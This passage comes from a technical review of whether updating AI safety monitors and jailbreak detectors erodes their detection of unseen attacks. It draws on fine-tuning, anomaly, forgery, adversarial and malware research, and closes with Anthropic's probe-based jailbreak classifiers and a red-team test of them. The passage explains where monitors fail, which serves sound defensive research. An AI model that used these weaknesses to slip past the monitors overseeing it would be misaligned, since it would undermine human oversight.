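| ImageNet photographs | ImageNetV2 | 71.5% | 69.7% | −1.8 |
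| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 92.3% | 82.7% | −9.6 |

Most of the average difference comes from the first three rows. Over the other seven, probing led by only about 1 point. The DomainNet result is also hard to attribute to the change of source alone, because fine-tuning did worse than probing even on new sketches (84.5% against 89.4%). Kumar and colleagues suggest that the training set of about 20,000 images may have been too small.

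The theory predicts two exceptions, and both appeared in the experiments. Fine-tuning beat probing on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, where the test images hardly differ from the training ones because the datasets' creators tried to repeat the original collection procedure. It also beat probing when the pretrained features were weaker. Kumar and colleagues repeated the Living-17 test with a network from MoCo-v1, an older pretraining method whose features gave 10% lower accuracy on ImageNet. Fine-tuning reached 71% on the unfamiliar species, compared with 66% for probing.

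LP-FT, which trains the head before fine-tuning the whole network, averaged 85.7% accuracy on images from the training source and 68.9% on images from the other source. On the other source, it scored about 10 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning and 3 points higher than probing. It also moved the features 10 to 100 times less than fine-tuning did. On Living-17, for example, the features of familiar species moved about one-seventeenth as far. This fits the proposed mechanism, although the smaller feature movement and the better generalisation could have separate causes.

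Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) later found the opposite order on DomainNet in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*. They trained image classifiers on one style at a time and tested them on the others. Of seven training methods, probing had the lowest accuracy on unfamiliar styles, at 61%, and full fine-tuning had the highest, at 73%. LoRA and the other methods that change only part of the network came close to full fine-tuning.

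The two experiments used different pretrained networks and different training data. Li and colleagues reported the best accuracy on unfamiliar styles at any point in training, whereas Kumar and colleagues used images from the training source to decide when to stop training. Feature quality may be the main reason for the disagreement. Li and colleagues used a network trained on 14 million labelled ImageNet images, and its features may have needed more change to handle drawings and infographics.

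### Accuracy before and after fine-tuning

None of these tests measured erosion, which requires a model that can do the task before it is adapted. OpenAI's CLIP, trained on images and captions from the web, is such a model. It can classify a photograph "zero-shot", with no training on the task, by checking which of several captions, such as "a photo of a lemon", fits best.

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and measured its accuracy on ImageNet and on five shifted versions of it:

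| Version of CLIP | ImageNet | Average of five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Before adaptation | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Last layer trained | 85.2% | 72.6% |
| All layers fine-tuned | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Last layer trained, then averaged with the original | 83.7% | 75.9% |
| All layers fine-tuned, then averaged with the original | 86.8% | 76.9% |

Scores on the shifted sets fell by 4.8 points after full fine-tuning and by 0.8 after training only the last layer. This drop is the image-classification counterpart of erosion. *Efficient and Versatile Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-shot Models* (2024) reports losses of 4.5 and 5.6 points for two other versions of CLIP.

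Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 6.3 points on ImageNetV2, the set most like the training data, and lowered it on the other four. The largest loss, 12.3 points, was on ImageNet-A. That set contains only photographs that an earlier network trained on ImageNet had misclassified, so it may be biased against any model that has since learned from ImageNet. But this bias would not explain the losses on sketches, artistic renditions and objects in unusual scenes.

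A badly initialised head can't be the whole cause of the erosion either. Wortsman and colleagues started fine-tuning from CLIP's own zero-shot classifier, which already worked well, and erosion still occurred. A developer updating a guard model also starts from a working head, but this may not be enough to prevent erosion.

Whether fine-tuning causes a loss depends heavily on the original model. In *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models separately on each of eight shifted versions of ImageNet and measured the change in accuracy on the other seven. A model pretrained only on ImageNet improved on the other sets by an average of 1.3 points with full fine-tuning, 0.9 with LoRA and 0.7 with linear probing. The effect also depended on the training set. Full fine-tuning on digitally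 corrupted photographs raised accuracy on the other sets by 5.9 points, while fine-tuning on ImageNet-A lowered it by 4.0.

Models pretrained on LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion web images with captions, started out more accurate on most of the shifted sets but lost far more accuracy with full fine-tuning. They ended up doing worse on shifted sets than models with much less pretraining. Linear probing worked best for them. Hwang and colleagues found this collapse in CLIP models, where it grew with the amount of pretraining data, but not in models pretrained on labelled images. Broadly capable models can lose more from narrow training, which may be a problem for monitors built on large language models.

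### Averaging weights, freezing layers and limiting movement

The last two rows of the CLIP table show a remedy that Wortsman and colleagues call WiSE-FT. The developer fine-tunes the model as usual, keeps a copy of the original, and averages the two sets of weights:

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

θ₀ is the original weights, θ₁ is the fine-tuned weights, and α is usually 0.5. Averaging produces a single model that takes no more compute to run. It raised the fully fine-tuned CLIP's score by 8.3 points on the shifted sets and 0.6 on ImageNet. The averaged model also beat the original by 3.5 points on the shifted sets, so it improved on both kinds of image.

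When only the last layer has changed, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' outputs. This helps because the models make different mistakes and each tends to be more confident on the kind of image it handles better. On sketches, for example, when the two models disagree, the original model's prediction prevails more often than the adapted one's. When all layers have changed, the averaged weights could in principle give useless predictions, as they do for two networks trained separately from random starting points. They work here because the fine-tuned model started from the original one, and accuracy stays high along the straight line between the two sets of weights.

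Averaging the old and new weights would also repair the invented monitor that could no longer separate an unobserved attack from a borderline harmless prompt after fine-tuning. The observed attack would then score 0.73, the unobserved attack 0.67 and the harmless prompt 0.66. A threshold between the last two would catch both attacks again, but the unobserved attack would score only 0.01 above the harmless prompt.

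Averaging also makes the choice of training settings less risky. Wortsman and colleagues found that accuracy under two learning rates could differ by only 0.3 points on ImageNet but by up to 8 points on the shifted sets. A developer who tuned a monitor's learning rate on known threats could lose that much accuracy on unknown ones without noticing.

A second approach fine-tunes only some of the layers. *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD* (2022) tested seven image models on five tasks where the test images came from a different source than the training images. With plain gradient descent, freezing only the first layer, which holds under 1% of the weights in a typical model, raised average accuracy on unfamiliar images from 71.9% to 76.7%. However, AdamW, a more common training algorithm, reached 76.0% with no layers frozen.

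Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, found that the best layers to train depend on what has changed. For tissue images from a new hospital, where the lighting differs, training only the first layer gave 95.6% accuracy, against 92.3% for training all layers. For satellite images from new regions, training the last three blocks of layers gave 44.9%, against 38.9%. But they trained on labelled examples of each change before testing on it. Their results are about adapting to a known change with little data, and a developer can't choose layers to suit a threat nobody has seen.

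The third approach penalises movement away from the starting weights. Its simplest form, L2-SP, adds a term to the training error:

(λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖²

A large λ stops the model learning the new task, and a small one barely restrains it. Tian, Huang and Kira (2024), in *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, attribute this problem to penalising every layer at every training step. Their method, SPD, instead checks each layer at each step. If the layer's overall movement so far still points in a direction that reduces the error, SPD leaves the layer alone. Otherwise, at the recommended initial strength, SPD pulls the layer back until it is no farther from its starting weights than it was one step earlier.

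*FRAMES-VQA* (2025) tested SPD on PaliGemma-3B, a model that answers questions about images. Average accuracy on unfamiliar question sets was 49.3% after full fine-tuning and 53.4% with SPD. FTP, which learns a separate limit on how far each layer's weights can move, reached 53.7%. On the training source, neither method scored more than half a point below full fine-tuning.

These gains do not carry over reliably to other models. In the same study, the larger LLaVA-7B scored 49.6% on unfamiliar sets after training with LoRA. SPD raised this to 51.3%, but weight averaging lowered it to 32.0% and LP-FT to 21.6%. LLaVA had scored only 2.5% before training, so averaging mixed in weights that could hardly do the task. LP-FT did badly even on the training source, which suggests that the training itself failed. In *LARGO* (2025), LP-FT and weight averaging scored slightly below LoRA alone when PaliGemma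 was tested on unfamiliar questions, at 40.4% and 40.2% against 40.8%. Averaging looks more promising for a monitor already in service, because its old weights can do the task.

### Language models as classifiers

Linear probing usually scores below full fine-tuning on text that resembles the training data. *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?* (2026) compared methods on text-classification tasks such as judging film reviews and sorting news articles. On ten of them, a linear probe scored between 0.3 and 6.3 points below full fine-tuning, while LoRA was within about half a point of full fine-tuning on most. Classifiers that a language model wrote for the same frozen network did slightly better than full fine-tuning on nine of the ten. The frozen features therefore held the necessary information, but the linear probe did not extract all of it.

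*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) trained 18 language models on 17 tasks. Average accuracy was 62.0% before training, 71.8% after full fine-tuning and 74.5% after LoRA. LoRA's lead could partly depend on training settings, since in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), LoRA and full fine-tuning classified unsafe prompts equally well once each had a suitable learning rate.

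The 18-model study also measured how training changed the models' internal representations, and found that full fine-tuning moved those of all the inputs to a task in nearly the same direction. These inputs all came from the task used in training, so the finding doesn't show how far the representations of unfamiliar inputs would have moved, and it doesn't rule out feature distortion.

Tomihari and Sato did test a change of text source. They trained RoBERTa to label 3,000 Amazon reviews as positive, negative or neutral, then tested it on three other sentiment datasets, including one of tweets. The average scores on those three were 49.9% for linear probing, 56.4% for full fine-tuning, 57.1% for LP-FT (probing followed by full fine-tuning) and 58.3% for LoRA. Most of probing's deficit came from SST-5, where it trailed full fine-tuning by almost 16 points. But probing was also the worst method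 on Dynasent and the second worst on the tweets, where only LoRA preceded by probing scored lower.

Reducing feature movement did not help much in this experiment. LP-FT moved the features of Amazon reviews about one-ninth as far as full fine-tuning did, but it gained less than a point on the unfamiliar datasets, which is within the variation between training runs. On images, Kumar and colleagues found a 10-point gain alongside a tenfold or greater reduction in movement. RoBERTa's features may be less suited to sentiment than CLIP's are to photographs, which would make them less useful to preserve.

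PaliGemma, a model that generates text, answered 37.2% of unfamiliar questions correctly before training, 47.8% after probing and 49.3% after full fine-tuning. The model was fairly weak at the task to begin with, so these results agree with the pattern Hwang and colleagues found in images.

Freezing the network doesn't guarantee that a classifier will transfer, either. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) trained probes to predict from a language model's activations whether its answers were correct. The probes did well on familiar question sets but largely failed on unfamiliar ones, where only one method, in one setting, beat a simple baseline that needs no training. Correct and incorrect answers also became harder to separate in the activations as the questions grew less like the training data. So a developer who replaced the baseline with a trained probe would get better results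 on familiar questions but probably worse results on unfamiliar ones, even though training the probe doesn't distort the network's features.

*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) found the same weakness in detectors of false answers from Gemma 3 12B. It trained them on two question sets and tested them on a third. Both a linear probe and a variant that also learns a prompt did poorly, probably because the sets differed in answer format and kinds of error.

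### From natural changes to attacks and new harms

The changes in these experiments are natural, such as a new hospital or a new source of reviews. Wortsman and colleagues chose them as representative of the real world "when no active adversary is present". The closest equivalent for a monitor is drift, so the results are weaker evidence about people who search for inputs that the monitor misses.

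Li and colleagues measured robustness to attacks and to unfamiliar image styles in the same training runs. Their attacks changed each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range, in ways chosen to fool the model. On Caltech256, a set of images of everyday objects, accuracy under attack rose to about 25% early in training and then fell to about 10%, while ordinary accuracy kept improving. Accuracy on unfamiliar image styles rose, levelled off, and declined only slightly at the end. Further training could therefore make a monitor easier to attack even if it still passes a test on new traffic.

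Fine-tuning has a less consistent effect on language models' robustness to attacks. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) found that training with LoRA made some models less robust to adversarial text and others more robust. Phi-2 and Gemma 2B, for example, became more robust after training on a dataset about political bias.

The tests also keep the categories fixed. A sketch of a lemon is still labelled a lemon, and tweets, like reviews, are labelled positive or negative. The shift is therefore more like a familiar harm in a new form than a new category of harm. The nearest evidence on new categories comes from Mai and colleagues (2024), who studied classifiers fine-tuned on data that lacked some of their classes. According to Hwang and colleagues' summary of that work, accuracy on the missing classes fell mostly because the scores were miscalibrated,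 not because the features had degraded, and adjusting the scores afterwards recovered much of the loss.

That repair works because each class has its own score to adjust. A monitor with a single score for "harmful" can't raise that score only for a missing category. A guard model with a separate score for each category could make this adjustment, but only for categories its developer has already defined.

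## Evidence from malware, image-forgery and anomaly detectors

Much like a safety monitor, detectors of malware, forged images and other anomalies must separate harmless inputs from bad ones, and new kinds of bad input keep appearing after training. Researchers in these fields have found both losses and gains in detecting kinds of bad input that the training data left out.

### Training on one kind of anomaly

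An anomaly detector can learn from normal examples alone and flag whatever differs from them. If its developers have also collected some anomalies, they can train it on those too. *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection* (Ye, Chen and Zheng, 2021) tested whether this helps the detector catch other kinds of anomalies.

In one experiment, the normal inputs were 6,000 pictures of tops from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothing. A detector called Deep SVDD learned to map tops close to a single point and scored each picture by its distance from that point. Deep SAD did the same, but also pushed 600 pictures of another kind of clothing away from the point. Ye and colleagues set every detector to flag 5% of tops and averaged the results over 100 runs. The table shows the share of each kind flagged, with an asterisk where the detector had trained on that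 kind:

| Kind of clothing | Trained on tops only | Tops and shirts | Tops and sneakers | Tops, shirts and sneakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirts | 9% | 71%* | 11% | 69%* |
| Pullovers | 13% | 90% | 13% | 90% |
| Coats | 14% | 92% | 13% | 91% |
| Dresses | 17% | 24% | 16% | 23% |
| Bags | 49% | 38% | 80% | 63% |
| Trousers | 32% | 7% | 31% | 5% |
| Boots | 92% | 29% | 100% | 95% |
| Sandals | 30% | 26% | 99% | 92% |
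| Sneakers | 55% | 12% | 100%* | 100%* |

Training on shirts cut detection of boots from 92% to 29%. Detection of trousers fell to 7%, barely above the 5% expected from flagging pictures at random. Because the false-positive rates match, this is very close to erosion, except that Ye and colleagues trained the two detectors separately instead of updating the first to get the second.

Reporting only the average would have hidden these losses. Mean detection rose from 38% to 40% across the eight kinds that neither detector had trained on, because large gains on pullovers and coats, which look like shirts, outweighed the losses.

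Training on sneakers did almost no harm to Deep SAD, although it lowered a related method's detection of trousers by 21 points. Ye and colleagues think the harm depends on how closely the labelled anomalies resemble normal inputs. Shirts look so much like tops that a detector must change its scores substantially to separate them, and the change affects other kinds of anomaly unevenly, whereas sneakers already stand out. Satellite images of soil gave a similar result. Deep SAD's detection of two of the four unseen kinds fell by 16 and 21 points when the labelled anomaly closely resembled the normal soil, but its detection of all four rose when the labelled anomaly looked very different.

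A jailbreak that reads like an ordinary request is more like the shirts than the sneakers, because a monitor has to learn a fine distinction to catch it. But these detectors were small networks without a language model's broad pretraining. They were also compared with a detector that had seen no anomalies, whereas most monitors have already trained on many kinds of harm when their developers adapt them.

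### Training on many kinds of anomaly

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, got much better results by training on varied anomalies. They started with networks that classify images or text and treated low confidence as a sign that an input was anomalous. They then fine-tuned each network to minimise

E[−log f_y(x)] + λ E[H(U; f(x′))]

The first term keeps the network accurate on normal inputs x with correct class y. The second is smallest when the network spreads its confidence evenly over all classes for an outlier x′. The weight λ was 0.5 for images and 1 for text.

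Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs on outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a huge collection from the web, then tested it on outliers from other sources, including textures and house numbers. To catch 95% of the test outliers, the classifier had to flag 34.9% of normal photographs before fine-tuning and 9.5% afterwards. For a classifier of newsgroup posts, the false-positive rate needed to catch 90% of outliers fell from 42.4% to 4.9%. Comparing false positives at a fixed detection rate is as fair as comparing detection rates at a fixed false-positive rate. Because the researchers fine-tuned an existing detector, this is a before-and-after test, and it shows that training on known outliers improved detection of outliers from other sources.

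Some of the test outliers may not have been very novel, since a collection that large probably includes scenes and textures like those in the test sets. But that overlap can't explain why a classifier of house numbers became better at detecting emojis after exposure to photographs of natural scenes.

The variety of the training anomalies probably explains most of the disagreement between the two studies. Hendrycks and colleagues found that a CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved when its outliers came from the ten classes of CIFAR-10. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, exposure to 30 outlier classes worked better than exposure to 10, but more than 30 added little. Variety also helped in the clothing experiment, where adding sneakers to the shirts used as training anomalies restored detection of boots, sandals and bags, but not of trousers, which look rather different from both shirts and sneakers.

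Similarity to normal inputs has mixed effects. In the text experiments, making the outliers more like normal text improved detection, because the network could otherwise separate the two using a trivial cue. Detectors seem to learn more from anomalies that resemble normal inputs, which is useful if those anomalies are varied but dangerous if they are all of one kind. Even with varied outliers, giving extra weight to the hardest ones made the network slightly worse at detecting plain noise.

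Artificial outliers were a poor substitute for real ones. When Hendrycks and colleagues made outliers by adding noise to normal images, the network memorised the noise and got no better at detecting anything else. Training on outliers from an image generator raised the false-positive rate on CIFAR-10 from 32.3% to 37.3%, while training on real ones lowered it to 11.8%. Monitor developers often train on attacks written by a language model. These attacks could share a style that the monitor learns to detect instead of the harm, although today's language models are far more capable than the image generators of 2018.

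### Detecting images from new generators

Fake-image detection offers a direct comparison of frozen and trained features. Ojha, Li and Lee (2023), in *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*, trained detectors on 360,000 real images and 360,000 fakes from a single generator, ProGAN. They tested them on 19 sets of images, nearly all from other sources, with real and fake images in equal numbers. One detector was a fully trained ResNet-50, a common image network. The other two used CLIP, with either every layer trained or only a linear classifier on its frozen features:

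| Detector | ProGAN (used in training) | CycleGAN | Latent diffusion | DALL-E | Average of 19 sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, all layers trained | 100% | 80.8% | 51.3% | 52.3% | 64.7% |
| CLIP, all layers trained | 98.9% | 78.8% | 50.7% | 53.2% | 60.6% |
| CLIP, frozen | 100% | 98.5% | 94.2% | 86.8% | 81.4% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the fully trained detectors had learned almost nothing useful for detecting images from diffusion models, which generate images differently from ProGAN. The ResNet labelled nearly all of these images as real. Ojha and colleagues explain that it had learned to look for ProGAN's characteristic pixel patterns and treated any image without them as real.

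Choosing the best threshold for each test set didn't solve the problem, as the ResNet's accuracy still averaged only 76.3%. But thresholds did distort some individual comparisons. On images from a generator called CRN, the frozen detector's accuracy was 59.5% and the ResNet's was 87.6%. Their average precision, which is measured across all thresholds and has a maximum of 100, was much closer, at 96.7 and 98.9.

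These results show a large generalisation gap in the trained detectors, but they don't show erosion. Neither CLIP detector existed before training on ProGAN, so neither had any earlier ability to lose. The ResNet caught 3% of the latent-diffusion fakes and wrongly flagged 0.4% of real images, which is poor but better than flagging at random.

Later work strengthened the case for frozen features. *Brought a Gun to a Knife Fight* (2025) reports that a linear classifier on a recent vision model was over 20% more accurate than specialised detectors on images collected from real use. Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *Simplicity Prevails*, found the same advantage with several such models, but these classifiers did badly on images where only a small region had been edited.

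A probe's starting weights also matter. *Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) replaced the probe's random starting weights with ones derived from written descriptions of real and AI-generated images. This raised one model's average on images from real use by 17.1 points, to 98.5%, without changing the model's features.

Part of the advantage may come from pretraining data. *Brought a Gun to a Knife Fight* found that recent models, unlike older versions, associate synthetic images with phrases such as "AI-generated". Their pretraining data probably included many generated images, so it may have covered a generator that is absent from the detector's own training data. Tests of monitors built on language models have the same problem.

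Researchers disagree about what full training does to the features. *Orthogonal Subspace Decomposition for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2024) finds that conventional training confines them to a few directions fitted to the known forgeries, and that preserving pretrained knowledge improves detection of new ones. This is broadly what feature distortion predicts. But *When Detectors Forget Forensics* (2026) finds that a fine-tuned CLIP kept most of its original structure and still grouped pictures by whose face they showed. It relied more on that structure for images it misclassified than for images it classified correctly. On this account, the detector fails on new forgeries partly because it relies on old features unrelated to forgery.

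Developers update detectors as new generators appear. *Generalizable and Adaptive Continual Learning Framework for AI-generated Image Detection* (2026) describes a detector that, over a series of 13 generators, starts an update whenever its accuracy on new images drops below 90%. *EvoKnow* (2026) freezes a shared set of features and adds a separate component for each new group of generators, so that later updates can't overwrite earlier ones.

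Most of this research measures whether detectors forget generators they learned in earlier updates. *DECODE* (2026) also updates a detector on eight generators in turn, then tests it on eleven it has never seen. It runs this test only on the final version, so a good score could hide a decline since the third or fourth update. Running the same test after every update would measure any decline directly.

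Of the fields covered here, image-forgery detection uses the technology most similar to safety monitoring, since both train classifiers on large pretrained models. But fakes can often be detected from fine pixel patterns, whereas harmful requests depend mostly on meaning, which pretrained language models already represent well. Another difference is that companies usually develop new image generators to produce better images, not to evade detectors.

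### Trade-offs between attacks on image classifiers

In research on adversarial training, an attacker slightly alters an image so that a classifier mislabels it, and the developer trains the classifier on such images with their correct labels. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) asked whether resisting one type of change makes a classifier more vulnerable to another.

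Making a classifier resist one kind of attack can weaken it against another. A proof of this uses a simple task in which the label is +1 or −1. One strong feature usually equals the label. Each of d weak features equals the label times a small number η, plus a lot of noise. A single weak feature is a poor guide to the label, but the sum of many is reliable. An attacker who can shift every feature by 2η reverses all the weak ones without flipping the strong one. An attacker who can shift features by a total of 2 can flip the strong one but barely move the sum. A classifier therefore has to rely on the strong feature to resist the first attack and on the sum to resist the second. Averaged over both attacks, every classifier is wrong at least half the time, so none beats guessing.

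If a classifier relied on the sum and its developer trained it against the first attack, it would lose its resistance to the second. Real networks often lack that resistance in the first place. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network got 0% of images right under either of two similar attacks, one changing every pixel slightly and one allowing larger changes to fewer pixels. Tramèr and Boneh found that training only against the first raised accuracy to 71.0% against it and to at least 16.4% against the second. The trade-off appeared when they trained one network against both. It classified 61.1% of images correctly under whichever attack worked better on each, far above the ordinary network's 0% but below the 66.2% they estimated was possible from the results of two specialised networks.

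Training harder against one attack can reverse an early gain. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, trained separate networks against pixel changes of increasing size and tested each on six other attacks, including artificial fog and snow. A score of 100 means that a network did as well as the best networks trained on the attack in question:

| Largest pixel change in training (out of 255) | Score on the attack used in training | Average score on six other attacks |
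|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 16 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Every level of training helped against the unseen attacks compared with no training, but training at size 32 scored 10.5 points lower than training at size 4. Whether adaptation looks harmful therefore depends on how much adversarial training the earlier version had. Some attacks are also worse to train on than others. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) found that training against strong elastic warping lowered accuracy against all four other types of attack. *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness* (2020) also found that adversarial training made classifiers worse at handling natural distortions, but that training on elastic distortions helped with nearly everything else.

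In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) came closest to the way developers update monitors. They first trained a CIFAR-10 classifier against one kind of pixel noise, then fine-tuned it when a warping attack appeared. Two other attacks, a second kind of pixel noise and a shift in colours, remained unknown.

| Version | Unaltered images | First noise (known) | Warping (new) | Second noise (unknown) | Colour shift (unknown) |
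|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 91.2% | 69.7% | 2.1% | 28.4% | 44.9% |
| Fine-tuned on warping only | 80.9% | 45.5% | 54.5% | 6.1% | 42.0% |
| Fine-tuned on warping and first noise | 84.7% | 57.9% | 54.3% | 14.4% | 51.1% |
| With a penalty, before the update | 89.4% | 69.8% | 48.2% | 34.0% | 65.5% |
| With a penalty, fine-tuned on warping only | 87.2% | 62.2% | 61.5% | 21.4% | 70.9% |

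Fine-tuning on warping alone cut accuracy against the second noise by 22 points. Accuracy on unaltered images, the closest measure here to a false-positive rate, fell by 10 points, so a general decline explains only part of the loss. Including the old attack in the update reduced the damage and improved resistance to colour shifts.

The penalty in the last two rows discourages the classifier's output from changing when an attacker alters an image. Dai and colleagues chose it because they proved that the difference in error between two attacks can't exceed a limit that grows with how much each attack changes the output. The penalty helped both before and after the update, but accuracy against the second noise still fell by 13 points.

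In the next update, fine-tuning the version trained on warping alone to resist the second noise raised accuracy against colour shifts, which were still unknown, from 42.0% to 63.5%. The same procedure can therefore reduce accuracy against unknown attacks in one round and improve it in the next, depending on which attacks are involved.

These experiments are unusually fair to both versions because the researchers rerun each attack against every version, but the results can still mislead if the attacks are weak. Tramèr and Boneh found networks that resisted attacks that use the network's gradients but failed against attacks that don't. Similarly, a monitor tested only with automated attacks could appear to have improved against new threats when human attackers would find it no harder to beat.

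The analogy with monitors is limited because small changes to pixels have no close equivalent in text. The categories again stay fixed, so the results also provide little evidence about new categories of harm.

### Malware and intrusion detectors

Traditional antivirus software looks for signatures, which are patterns taken from known malicious files. A classifier trained on known attacks similarly relies on patterns from those attacks, but learns them itself. An anomaly detector looks for departures from normal behaviour. Ye and colleagues compared training on known attacks with anomaly detection on recordings of mobile-phone radio traffic, again with 5% false positives. A detector trained only on normal traffic caught 99% of two wideband attacks but at most 3% of two narrowband ones. Adding examples of one narrowband attack to the training data raised detection of both narrowband attacks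 to at least 93%, but cut detection of the wideband ones to 38% and 50%.

Keeping both detectors and flagging whatever either one flags would probably still miss some of what the original detector caught on its own, because each would need a stricter threshold.

Malware classifiers also get worse over time as attackers write new malware. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi et al., 2018) tested three published classifiers on 129,000 Android apps spanning more than three years. Earlier studies had reported F1 scores as high as 0.99 (on a scale from 0 to 1). The paper argues that such scores are often inflated. Some studies used unrealistic proportions of malware, which distorts F1, and in others a classifier could learn from apps released after the ones it was tested on. Randomly splitting a collection of jailbreaks into training and test sets would give a monitor the same unfair advantage.

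Malware changes, as jailbreaks do, so a classifier can decay in this way even if nobody touches it, which makes this decay different from erosion. Retraining is the usual remedy, but an extended version of *TESSERACT* (2024) found that even retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time. New malware, the retraining itself or both could cause that inconsistency. Separating the causes would take a before-and-after test, like the one researchers have run on a PowerShell script classifier.

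Malware detection is most like monitoring in that attackers can test their work against a detector and change it until it gets through. The evidence that malware detectors get worse over time is therefore a good reason to expect that monitors will need regular updates, but it provides little information about whether those updates weaken monitors against unknown threats.

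## Safety detectors with frozen features compared with retrained ones

Freezing a pretrained model's features helped image-forgery detectors recognise images from new generators. Anthropic's *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test of this idea on safety monitors. The researchers trained jailbreak detectors with frozen, partly frozen and fully trainable features on the same data, then tested them on attacks that partly differed from the training data. They wanted to save money, since a separate guard model can add about 25% to the cost of running the model it protects.

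### Anthropic's cheap jailbreak detectors

The training data was about 70,000 prompts, half of which sought information about building biological weapons. Claude models wrote all the prompts from lists of permitted and restricted content. The researchers then varied the prompts by translating them, encoding them in ciphers or inserting them into jailbreak templates.

Three of the detectors were linear probes on the frozen activations of a large Claude model:

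- The mean probe averages the activations over all the tokens in a prompt.
- The moving-average probe gives each token its own score s_t and keeps a running average, m_t = 0.5 s_t + 0.5 m_{t−1}. The prompt's score is the highest value that m_t reaches.
- The suffix probe adds a question asking whether the prompt contains harmful biological information, then reads the activations at the last token, where the model should have gathered what it needs to answer.

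The moving average matters for long prompts. If three neighbouring tokens in a 1,000-token prompt score 1 and the rest score 0, the plain average is 0.003, but the moving average reaches 0.875.

For the partly trained detectors, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues kept most of the large model frozen and retrained a copy of its last 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers to answer the added question with "harmful" or "not". They also fully trained classifiers of five sizes. The largest was as big as the protected model, and the others needed about 25%, 9%, 2% and 0.6% as much compute to run.

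The test used about 6,500 harmful prompts. Around 4,000 were dangerous biology questions, disguised using both techniques from the training data and similar ones held out of it. The other 2,500 came from people. These included prompts that had drawn a harmful reply when Sharma and colleagues invited 405 participants to attack a version of Claude guarded by earlier classifiers, with rewards of up to $15,000. Some of the harmless test prompts came from OR-Bench, a collection of acceptable requests that look harmful.

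### A score for strict thresholds

False-positive rates between 0.1% and 1% make up less than a hundredth of the range that ordinary AUROC covers. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used log-space AUROC instead, which plots the detection rate against the logarithm of the false-positive rate and measures the area between 0.1% and 10%. Scaled to run from 0 to 1, it is

A = ½ ∫ D(10ᵘ) du, from u = −3 to u = −1

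where D(f) is the detection rate at a false-positive rate of f. The stretch from 0.1% to 1% now counts as much as the stretch from 1% to 10%.

Two detectors can still have the same average detection rate but differ at the false-positive rates that matter. Suppose one catches 40%, 60% and 80% of attacks at false-positive rates of 0.1%, 1% and 10%, and another catches 20%, 60% and 100%. If straight lines connect those points on a logarithmic false-positive scale, both average 0.6, but the first catches twice as many attacks at the 0.1% rate.

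### One retrained layer was nearly enough

| Detector | Approximate running cost (large model = 100%) | Performance on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.1% | Below the smallest fully trained classifier |
| Moving-average probe | 0.1% | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| Suffix probe | 3% | About the same as the moving-average probe |
| Large model, last layer retrained | 4.25% | Slightly above the 25% classifier |
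| Large model, all layers trained | 100% | Slightly above the partly trained versions |

The costs of the moving-average probe, the mean probe and the one-layer detector are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the model's architecture secret.

Retraining more layers had no clear effect. The versions with 2, 4, 8 and 16 retrained layers all scored slightly below the fully trained model, and the differences between them were no larger than the differences between training runs.

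The fully trained model did no worse on this test than the version with one retrained layer, and scores did not fall as more layers became trainable. This suggests that feature distortion was not the main influence on performance. But these detectors depart from the assumptions of Kumar and colleagues' theorem, since they kept the language model's output layer and were trained on 70,000 prompts in many disguises. The researchers also set the learning rate in inverse proportion to the number of retrained layers, so full training used a far lower rate than one-layer training.

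The partly trained detectors look worse when judged by their error on familiar data than by their test scores. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues measured each detector's loss on the last 100 batches of training data, before training on them. The partly trained detectors had much higher losses than fully trained classifiers with the same test score. Their losses were similar to those of much smaller classifiers that did far worse on the test. A developer choosing between them by their fit to known attacks would have underrated the partly trained detectors. The researchers attribute this mismatch to a larger model's features generalising better to unfamiliar prompts.

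That is plausible, but loss and AUROC measure different things. A detector that gives every harmful prompt a 60% chance of being harmful and every harmless one a 40% chance has a perfect AUROC of 1, yet its average loss is 0.51. Another that is always 99% confident but wrong on 2% of prompts has a lower loss, 0.10, and a lower AUROC, 0.98. The partly trained detectors may therefore have had high losses because they were less confident, or too confident when they were wrong, and not because they separated familiar prompts badly. Comparing all the detectors' AUROC on familiar prompts would settle this.

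### What the mixed test could hide

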